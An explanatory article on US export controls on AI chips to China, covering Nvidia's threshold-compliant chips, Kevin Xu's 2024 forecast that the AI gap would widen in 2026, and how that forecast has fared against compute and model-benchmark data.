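# Kevin Xu's Interconnected on US chip export controls and Nvidia's China business

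## Who is Kevin Xu, and what do the export controls restrict?

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, or the machines that make them, to China, and it often refuses to grant one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to build and run AI models, has repeatedly redesigned its products to comply. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected, has followed the controls and Nvidia's response from the start. In October 2024 he judged that the controls were working and that the American lead in AI would widen in 2026. Few people in this debate date their forecasts, and 2026 is now nearly over.

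### Xu, his newsletter and his fund

In *Self Re-Introduction*, Xu (2024) describes working on presidential campaigns in North Carolina and New Hampshire, then holding a political appointment in the Commerce Department and the White House under Barack Obama. Commerce houses BIS, but Xu left Washington years before the first controls on AI chips. After law school he worked at technology companies, mostly in cloud infrastructure and tools for programmers. His newsletter's About page lists former employers including GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, and PingCAP, a database company founded in Beijing. He now writes and invests.

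Xu started Interconnected in early 2020 and wrote every post in both English and Chinese for more than three years. It covers the intersection of technology, business and geopolitics, and much of its coverage is about cloud computing, open source software and Chinese technology companies. By December 2024 it had more than 10,000 subscribers, including at least seven national governments. One of its regular categories is the "cloud war", Xu's term for US-China competition over large computing systems in data centres, both at home and abroad.

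His firm, Interconnected Capital, runs a small fund that recently has held only five to seven positions at a time, so each one matters to him. Most of his quarterly letters list the holdings, so anyone can check them against his views. At the end of March 2024, according to *Q1 2024 Inner Scorecard* (2024), he held call options on the Chinese internet group Alibaba, a bet that its shares would rise. *H1 2024 Performance Letter* (2024) lists shares in both Alibaba and Nvidia as of 31 July. He later sold everything, which Xu (2024), in *Q3 2024 Clock Starts Anew*, said he had to do before putting his own money into a new fund, whose performance record began on 1 October 2024.

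That date matters because, when Xu argued later the same month that the controls were working, he said he had no stake in either side. That may well have been true of his portfolio that day, since he had sold Nvidia and Alibaba, but he published no list of holdings for mid-October. It was no longer true by 1 January 2025, when the *2024 Annual Letter* (2025) shows that he owned Kingsoft Cloud, a Chinese cloud company. Six months later, *Q2 2025 Update* (Xu, 2025) listed Alibaba again, together with WeRide, a Chinese robotaxi firm. He still held WeRide at the end of March 2026, according to *Q1 2026 Performance Update* (2026). The most recent list, for 30 June 2026 in *H1 2026 Performance Update* (2026), includes no Chinese company.

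Nvidia has not appeared in any of Xu's public lists of holdings since he sold it, though the October 2025 letter is only for subscribers. But he has owned other companies that the rules could help or hurt: Intel, which sells its own AI chips, and Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking tools. In June 2026 he held both Applied Materials shares and put options on them, which pay out if the price falls. Xu called AI hardware "export control sensitive" in the 2024 annual letter. None of this points to an obvious bias. Controls that work hurt Chinese cloud companies, so his Kingsoft holding gave him, if anything, a reason to hope he was wrong.

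Much of his writing on the controls, including several essays that address the chip rules directly, is available only to subscribers, who pay $100 a year. The paid essays, marked with a dollar sign in his *Archive*, include *Second Order Effects of the Expanded US AI Chips Ban* (2023), *H20 and the Broken Export Control Debate* (2025), and essays on China's investigation of Nvidia and on Huawei's ambitions abroad. The October 2024 forecast, *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026* (2024), is also paid, at least on his own site. The free essays are mostly about related subjects. They include *Contours of a US-China Tech Grand Bargain* (2025), on what a deal between the two governments might contain, and posts on the White House AI Action Plan, AI in the Middle East and Nvidia's move to manufacture in America.

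### October 2022: chips, tools and people

Before October 2022, American controls mostly named particular companies, such as Huawei, or barred sales to military users. A Chinese buyer that was not on a list could order what it liked and pass it on. The controls that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 applied to the whole country. BIS justified them on military grounds, and Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) quotes the bureau's concern about weapons of mass destruction and about faster, more accurate military planning. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the policy "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations" in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022).

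The package restricted sales of advanced AI chips and of parts for Chinese supercomputers. It also restricted the tools for making such chips, so that China could not make the chips it could no longer buy. Exporters needed a licence to send equipment to Chinese plants that made logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or the denser kinds of memory. The most obvious customer to be hurt was SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

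BIS also took the unusual step of requiring "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before helping such a plant in any way, even if no American product was involved. Otherwise, an American engineer could legally have installed or serviced a Japanese or Dutch machine in Shanghai. BIS also applied the chip limits to products made abroad with American technology. Without that, the ban would have been largely ineffective, since the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips.

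The weak point was the definition of an advanced chip. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The second was set at 600 gigabytes per second. A powerful chip with slow links seemed less of a worry because training, the building of an AI model from data, can take thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave expensive processors waiting.

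Nvidia knew the outline of the controls before the package came out. In a filing quoted in Design & Reuse's *New U.S. Rule Could "Impair" China's AI Progress*, the company said the government had told it to get licences for its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips, and for any future chip that reached roughly the A100's level in "both peak performance and chip-to-chip I/O performance". A chip that fell short on either measure could be exported without a licence, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links but the same computing power. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the A800, based on the A100, ran its links at 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with the same kind of cut. Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of these chips, and SemiAnalysis concluded in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* (2023) that Commerce had set its limits too loosely to hold China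 back.

### October 2023: how the rules score a chip

BIS responded on 17 October 2023 by dropping the link-speed condition. Computing power alone now determined whether a chip needed a licence, so the A800 and H800 required one, like the chips they were based on. SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* noted that the change also covered AI chips from Intel and AMD.

The measure of power is total processing performance, or TPP:

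TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is there because a chip works faster on short, less precise numbers than on long ones. Multiplying by the length puts the two on one scale. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. On 8-bit numbers it manages about 624 trillion, and 624 × 8 is 4,992 again. The limit is 4,800, so the A100 is just over it. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations, which gives 15,824, more than three times the limit. (Nvidia often advertises double that speed, counting a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. The rule does not count it.)

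SemiAnalysis explained that a supercomputer built from many weaker, legal chips joined by fast links would get around a limit on each chip. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An A100 measures about 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If it were split into two equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 2,496, far below 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0. Under the 2023 rule, any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence, so both halves would need one.

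A second, lighter tier covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could ship these chips if they notified BIS in advance and the bureau raised no objection.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below both tiers. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 points below the lower tier. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimetres, but with most of the computing power switched off, so its density is 2.9, below 3.2.

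| Chip | TPP | Density (TPP per mm²) | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence under 2022 rule? | Licence under 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | under 600 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

Because link speed was no longer part of the export-control test, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100, a faster link than its previous chip for China had.

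BIS can still license the export of a chip that scores above a limit. Its default was to refuse licences for China, but in January 2026 it relaxed this policy for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains.

In the 2023 package, BIS also required licences for advanced chips going to more than forty additional countries, and for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which could otherwise have bought the chips through foreign subsidiaries. It also tightened the limits on chipmaking tools. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) judged the package more ambitious than the original controls and described it as a bet that allies and industry would cooperate and that the United States would innovate faster than China could find substitutes.

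Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a particular line, she would "control it the very next day." The H20 was such a chip, and it went on sale in China in 2024 without a licence.

### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, and the rest of the world

When Xu made his forecast in October 2024, the 2023 rules were in force. The third package came on 2 December. Its main new target was high-bandwidth memory, which modern AI chips depend on. This memory consists of chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. A Chinese company could design a processor and have it made in China, then buy the memory from South Korea, and BIS wanted to cut off that supply. The package also added two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment to the controls. It affected about 140 companies,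 according to a Reuters report relayed in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #restrictions*.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule", which covered chip exports to the rest of the world. The administration worried that Chinese users would get access through third countries to chips Nvidia could not sell to China. Smugglers could ship the chips on to China, or Chinese firms could legally rent them in data centres abroad (the cloud rental gap).

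The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips more or less freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Most countries fell in between, each with a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Individually approved data centre companies could install chips there beyond that cap. The rule would also have restricted exports of the most powerful closed AI models themselves.

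The rule never took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it. This removed the country ceilings but left the limits of 2022 to 2024 in place.

### What the limits left alone

BIS did not limit how fast a finished processor can read its own memory in any of these packages. The December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but the same memory could still go to China if it was already mounted beside an H20. The H20 has a lot of this memory and reads it at about 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with about 3.35 for the standard H100, although its TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's.

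This matters for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's stored numbers from memory for each piece. If each piece requires reading all of a 70-gigabyte model, the H20 can generate at most 57 pieces a second for a single user, and the H100 about 48. The H100's extra computing power helps little here because the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. It helps much more in training and when one chip answers many users at once, because the chip then does much more arithmetic each time it reads the model.

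A reader commenting on ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, thought the omission was deliberate and that BIS had always been content to let inference chips through. It may equally have been an oversight, because the limits date from 2022, when training was the main concern and few people had yet paid to run large models at scale. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said that Nvidia had shipped more than a million H20s to China in 2024 and that a control on the chip was overdue. Washington began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but reversed the decision within months, as Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts.

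## Why did Xu conclude in 2024 that the controls were working, and did his forecast hold?

In *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*, published on 14 October 2024, Xu argued that the controls would show results in 2026, because of an Nvidia product that had barely begun to ship. There was little outward sign at the time that they were working. Nvidia was selling H20s in China without a licence, Huawei kept releasing AI chips, and several Chinese models did about as well as GPT-4, the OpenAI model that had led the field the year before. Xu argued that none of this was evidence against the policy. He has been right about computing power but, so far, not about the models. The best Chinese open model trails the best public American ones by about three months, which is less than the estimates he was hearing in 2024.

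### The argument of October 2024

Xu starts from the fact that the limit is fixed while Nvidia's chips keep improving. The A100, from 2020, is just above the TPP limit, and the H100 that followed is at more than three times the limit. In Blackwell, the generation Nvidia was about to ship when Xu wrote, each processor performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000, more than eight times the limit. A Chinese company that buys only legal chips therefore falls further behind with each generation, even if BIS never changes the rules again.

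Xu argued that nobody had seen this yet because Chinese firms had stockpiled enough older chips to match GPT-4, which OpenAI was rumoured to have trained on 25,000 A100s. In 2024 alone, Nvidia shipped a million or more H20s to China, with the combined TPP of about 474,000 A100s, or nineteen GPT-4 clusters. That figure overstates their usable computing power, since they belonged to many owners and nobody gets full performance out of so many weak chips. Still, a Chinese model as good as GPT-4 was poor evidence that the controls had failed.

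Blackwell was going to change this, partly because Nvidia sells it in a different form. Data centres mostly bought H100s in servers of eight, but the main Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs, the processors that do AI calculations. Each GPU exchanges data with the others at 1,800 gigabytes per second, twice the H100's speed, so software can treat the rack almost as a single chip. A very large model fits in one rack, whereas engineers previously had to spread it over many servers with much slower connections between them.

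Xu put the gain over Hopper, the H100's generation, at 4 times in training and 30 times in inference, which matches Nvidia's best-case figures. Raw computing power per processor rises only about 2.5 times. Most of the rest comes from the links between processors and, in inference, from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 cannot do. Customers who run smaller models or can wait longer for answers gain much less than 30 times. Xu's argument depends less on the size of the gain than on China being unable to buy the newer hardware legally.

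Xu arrived at 2026 by allowing about a year for installation. The racks are hard to install because each draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, and most existing data centres had neither the power nor the plumbing. Xu wrote in the essay's subtitle that Blackwell moves the "chip war" to the "cloud war", and he had used almost the same words that July about OpenAI's decision to cut off users in China.

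Xu concluded, "Export control is working; don't mess with it." He did not count Huawei's persistence against the policy, because he thought the goal was never to make Huawei give up. Huawei could therefore go on improving its Ascend chips while the controls worked. His forecast should be judged by the gap between the two countries, so Chinese progress counts against it only if the Americans fail to progress faster.

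He also wrote that he could be proved wrong if a new administration loosened the rules (the presidential election was three weeks away) or if Chinese firms rented Blackwell racks in other countries.

### DeepSeek's R1, three months later

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem in writing before it answers, a technique that OpenAI had introduced to the public only the previous September. It is also open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 reached a level that a closed model, one available only through its developer, had first reached 130 days earlier.

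Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them more efficiently.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* replied that the controls had hardly been tried. DeepSeek used H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. On this account, R1 is evidence about the loophole in the 2022 rules and only weak evidence about the rules that replaced them. The American side also didn't have its new chips yet, since Nvidia had only begun to fill Blackwell orders and most would arrive late in 2025.

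DeepSeek also had unusual access to chips for a Chinese lab. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres, and only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, then owned as many chips. Xu similarly warned his readers not to extrapolate too far from DeepSeek, which had a quant fund behind it and no business model to worry about, advantages that few labs anywhere share.

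The efficiency argument is harder to dismiss, but it is weaker than it looks. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss* points out that DeepSeek probably needed a lot of computing power to find its efficient methods by trial and error, and that its leaders openly acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in compute. DeepSeek also published many of the methods, so an American lab with more chips can use them too.

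So R1 mostly fits Xu's account, which had already allowed for the stockpile. But he had accepted only that Chinese firms had enough chips to match GPT-4, and R1 was well past GPT-4. The defence that the controls had not yet had time to work could hold for a year or two at most. Most of those delayed Blackwell racks have now been in American data centres for about a year, so his forecast can now be tested.

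### Computing power in 2026

Here the forecast has held. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has received 72 per cent of all AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has been rising and reached 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

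Other estimates of the American lead are close to this one. Parrack (2026) puts it at 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang, who writes about China's technology, puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

The estimates differ partly because it is unclear what should count as Chinese. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms use through the cloud. Its estimate is the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, an eighth of the world's total, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Even the top of that range is below the equivalent of around 5 million H100s that Google alone owns, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

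The difference is just as stark at individual sites, where Xu's "cloud war" would be fought. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The United States would probably lead by a wide margin even if export controls didn't limit what Nvidia could sell to China, because American companies also have far more money to spend. US private investors put $258.9 billion into AI in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, according to Stanford's AI Index, as quoted by Futurism. These figures leave out state money, which matters more in China. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

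何 writes in the Taiwanese report that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their computing power. The average AI chip in China is thus about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect from a limit on power per chip. If Chinese firms had the same number of chips, but each was as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, the American lead would fall from about 7 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. This estimate is rough, because Chinese firms might have bought fewer chips, or more, if better ones had been on offer. But it suggests that the controls account for a good part of the lead, and that money and demand account for much of the rest.

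### Models in 2026

Xu reported in 2024 that the people he heard from put China between six months and two years behind. Raschka has since tried to measure the lag more exactly. He counts the days between an open-weight model's release and the earlier date when a public closed model first scored as well on an index that combines many tests.

The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows each day until the next strong open model appears, and it was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It may be fairer to measure the lag from 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, as Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That makes it 52 days. On another index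 that week, Kimi scored above Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in this field. The British government's AI Security Institute measured a similar lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

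Three months is below the range that Xu heard, and six to seven months is at its lower end. But nobody in 2024 specified which tests that range referred to, so the comparison is loose. A forecast that a gap will widen needs the same measurement at two dates, and three such pairs exist:

| Source | What it measures | Earlier lag | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, open models on average | About 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May) |
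| Raschka | General ability, leading Chinese open models on release | 130 days (R1, January 2025) | 95 days (Kimi K3), 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch's figure has moved just one month in the direction Xu predicted, and the other two have moved the opposite way. These numbers make it hard to argue that the gap between public models widened in 2026.

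Blackwell did arrive, and American labs pulled ahead for a time, roughly when Xu said they would. The venture investor Tunguz credits the first models trained on Blackwell, along with better designs, for a "step change" at the top of the rankings that began in 2026 with GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5. But Moonshot reached the level of Fable 5.1 within about two months of Fable 5.1's release.

Both of the exceptions Xu attached to his forecast have partly come true, which makes the forecast harder to judge. In January 2026 the Trump administration opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and the Institute for Security and Technology judged that this would help Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term. Xu could fairly say that Washington did interfere. Chinese firms also rent computing power abroad. But the H200 is a Hopper-generation chip with well under half the computing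 power of a Blackwell processor, and China has only an eighth of the total even in the estimate that includes rented chips. Neither change comes near to closing the gap in computing power, so neither can fully explain why the models are so close.

### What the lag in months leaves out

Raschka's comparison covers only models the public can use, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If, for example, an American lab holds a finished model for four months before release and Moonshot holds its own for one month, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but a company that is behind has more reason to publish quickly.

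The tests probably favour the followers, because developers can tune a model to public questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. It also found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1. A comparison that starts in January 2025 should therefore make Xu's forecast look more accurate, yet the lags Raschka measured have shrunk since then.

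Scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, considers closed models more robust in practice than open ones with similar scores. Even before R1, DeepSeek had nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on scores alone. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, reached 94.1 on a composite of benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

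Months are also an odd unit for measuring the lag when the pace of progress changes. The four-month lag that Epoch measured in early 2026 is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If models improve faster each year, a constant lag in months means a growing difference in ability, and Xu's forecast would look better if the lag were measured by ability.

Open models are also only a proxy for Chinese ones. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the closed leaders on Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as Kimi. Export controls can hardly explain an American company's lag.

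These caveats make the real gap larger than three months, perhaps much larger. Wang estimates that it is six to nine months for the leading labs. But the caveats don't show that the gap has grown since 2024. Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (a different newsletter from Xu's Interconnected), found it surprising that closed models had not pulled further away, given how much more computing power their developers have. Part of the explanation may be that following takes less computing power than leading. A lab that knows an approach works can skip the failed experiments, and it can train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

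The advantage in compute may show up instead in how much AI each country can run. Parrack argues that more chips mean more AI systems working in parallel, on research and across the economy, so a lead in compute becomes more valuable as models get better. Blackwell's largest claimed gain was in inference, where Chinese companies have felt the shortage. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, as Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot planned to publish the weights within the following week so that other companies could run the model on their own chips.

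## How do Nvidia's chips still reach China, and what has Xu said about each route?

A Chinese AI company that is short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, has three ways to get Nvidia's. It can buy the chips that Washington licenses for sale to China, buy smuggled ones, or rent chips in another country. Nvidia legally shipped more than a million H20s to China in 2024, but legal sales have since almost stopped, at least as much because of Beijing as because of Washington. Smuggling continues, though nobody has measured its scale well. Renting was largely open until BIS restricted it on 19 November 2026.

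### The H20: Washington relents, Beijing refuses

Xu expected little from the legal trade. In October 2024 Nvidia was rumoured to be planning a version of Blackwell for China, which he called the GB20, and he thought it would arrive too late to matter. It would also have been weak, because staying under the same limits as the H20 would have required a TPP below 2,400, about 6 per cent of a full Blackwell processor's. Nvidia did offer China a modest Blackwell chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, in the summer of 2025, but by September China's internet regulator had told the big technology companies to stop testing and ordering it. Xu was right that such a chip would not matter, though Beijing's intervention was a large part of the reason.

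Xu's judgment on the H20 held up less well. In mid-April 2025, he wrote that Nvidia was getting good at lobbying Washington. Reports had said that the administration dropped its plan to restrict the chip after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Shortly after Xu published, news broke that the Commerce Department would require a licence for the H20 indefinitely. He added a note to the post conceding that Nvidia's lobbying still had some way to go.

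Nvidia warned investors that it might have to write off $5.5 billion in H20s and parts it had already made or ordered. The final charge was lower, at $4.5 billion, because Nvidia could reuse some of the materials. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

In July, Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences after all, and in August the Trump administration said it would take 15 per cent of the revenue. Lawyers doubted that this was legal, since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect.

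Meanwhile, Beijing had started to discourage purchases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made matters worse by saying on television that the aim was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door, and over the following weeks officials pressed companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

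China's market regulator had already opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia in December 2024, which Xu discussed in *Why is China Investigating Nvidia* (2024), an essay for subscribers. The case concerns Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. When China approved the deal in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, but American export controls later made that condition hard to meet. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law.

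Nvidia sold very few H20s after Washington's reversal, though Brookings' *Ball game's over* states that it sold none. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, put H20 sales at about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025 and said that large orders had never materialised. At roughly $12,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 H20s. Washington's 15 per cent share would have come to $7.5 million.

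### The H200: a much better chip, and still few sales

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. This was a much bigger concession, because the H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. In January BIS issued a rule to implement the announcement, saying it would consider applications case by case. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China, and Nvidia may send China no more than half the number it sells in the United States. Testing the chips in the United States also avoided the problem of an export tax, because the government could collect its 25 per cent as a tariff when they entered the country.

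Beijing was again harder to satisfy than Washington. In early January, Chinese customs officers were reportedly turning H200s away. Later that month, Beijing reportedly granted conditional approvals to some of the largest internet companies. Kress said in February that Washington had licensed small quantities, but that Nvidia had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether China would let them in.

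Nine months later, Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing of 17 November. This does not rule out H200 deliveries in the meantime, but a company with steady Chinese orders would be unlikely to leave them out of its forecast.

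Nvidia can clearly pay for its research without sales to China. China accounted for $17.1 billion of its revenue, or 13 per cent, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion, 103 per cent more than a year earlier. Huang estimated in 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company. That would be about $12.5 billion a quarter, or a tenth of the $130 billion that Nvidia expects from the rest of the world this quarter.

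### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang and David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, argued that selling to China serves American interests and that a ban protects Huawei from its strongest competitor. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and money. Each chip Nvidia sells also replaces a Huawei sale, which leaves Huawei with less money to spend on its next generation of chips and fewer programmers finding the faults in its software.

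The Institute for Progress and Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, thought this was a bad trade for the H20. China was short of computing power, and the H20 is good at inference. Inference had become more important because reasoning models such as R1 need a lot of it, and labs also use it to produce training data for their next models. The critics also doubted that Huawei would lose much. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, an H20 adds to China's total computing power without reducing Huawei's sales.

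Beijing's refusal is awkward for both sides, but most of all for Huang and Sacks, because their plan needs a willing buyer. Chinese officials evidently agree that dependence on CUDA is real and harmful, which is why they will not let it deepen. Sacks acknowledged in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips, and thought it was doing so because it wanted semiconductor independence. Offering China American chips will not do much to hold Huawei back, because Beijing can decline them whenever Huawei needs customers.

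China turned down the H20, which is a difficulty for the critics who had described the chip as very valuable to China. But the companies that would have used it did want it, as the sales of early 2025 show. The government refused it, and a government may accept a shortage now in return for a domestic industry later. So the critics' estimate of the chip's value can be right even though the harm they feared from the July reversal mostly did not happen. They also still have a reason to worry about the H200. Beijing could admit just enough H200s for its best labs to train on and reserve the rest of the market for Huawei. The United States would then have supplied the computing power without gaining China's dependence in return.

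Xu's essay on this dispute, from late July 2025, is for subscribers. It is subtitled "Guess what, Chinese tech companies hate Huawei too!" and filed under both Nvidia and Huawei. A free post from the week before, *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* (Xu, 2025), covers the same rivalry in other countries. In it, Xu called the administration's plan to export complete packages of American chips and models a logical step, because Huawei was already selling its own packages and the only way to counter them was to compete directly. His reasoning is close to Huang's, but he was writing about allied countries, where customers are free to choose, so it doesn't follow that he would support selling the same chips to China.

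### Smuggling

Xu did not think smuggling weakened the controls much. He argued in October 2024 that even if some 100,000 H100s had reached China illegally, they were scattered among many owners and so mattered little compared with a single cluster of the same size, like the one Elon Musk's xAI had just built in Memphis. A hundred companies with a thousand chips each cannot train the very large models that one company can train with 100,000.

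This is a good argument about the largest training runs, but it covers less of what AI companies do than it did in 2024. Inference does not need a large cluster, since one eight-chip server can run many models. Researchers also test most of their ideas on small groups of chips. And training a first-rate model may take fewer chips than Xu's comparison implies. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, so a smuggled batch of that size would have been enough to train it.

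In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as powerful as an H100, their combined TPP was about 2.2 billion, compared with about 2.4 billion for the million H20s that Nvidia sold to China legally that year. Smuggling may therefore have supplied almost as much raw computing power as legal H20 sales, but at the low end of the estimate it would have supplied less than a tenth as much.

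Xu found this uncertainty maddening. In his post on the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, he complained that Nvidia issued "full-throated denials" while the people who claimed to know the scale of smuggling would not show how they knew. The think tank had explained its method a month earlier, but the width of its estimate, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, tends to support his complaint.

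Nvidia's denials have since weakened. In 2025 Huang said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. When two House committees interviewed him on 1 December 2026, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). That account comes from the committee's Republican majority, which is hostile to him. According to the same account, he would not say whether he stood by his earlier statement and could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to a customer called Megaspeed.

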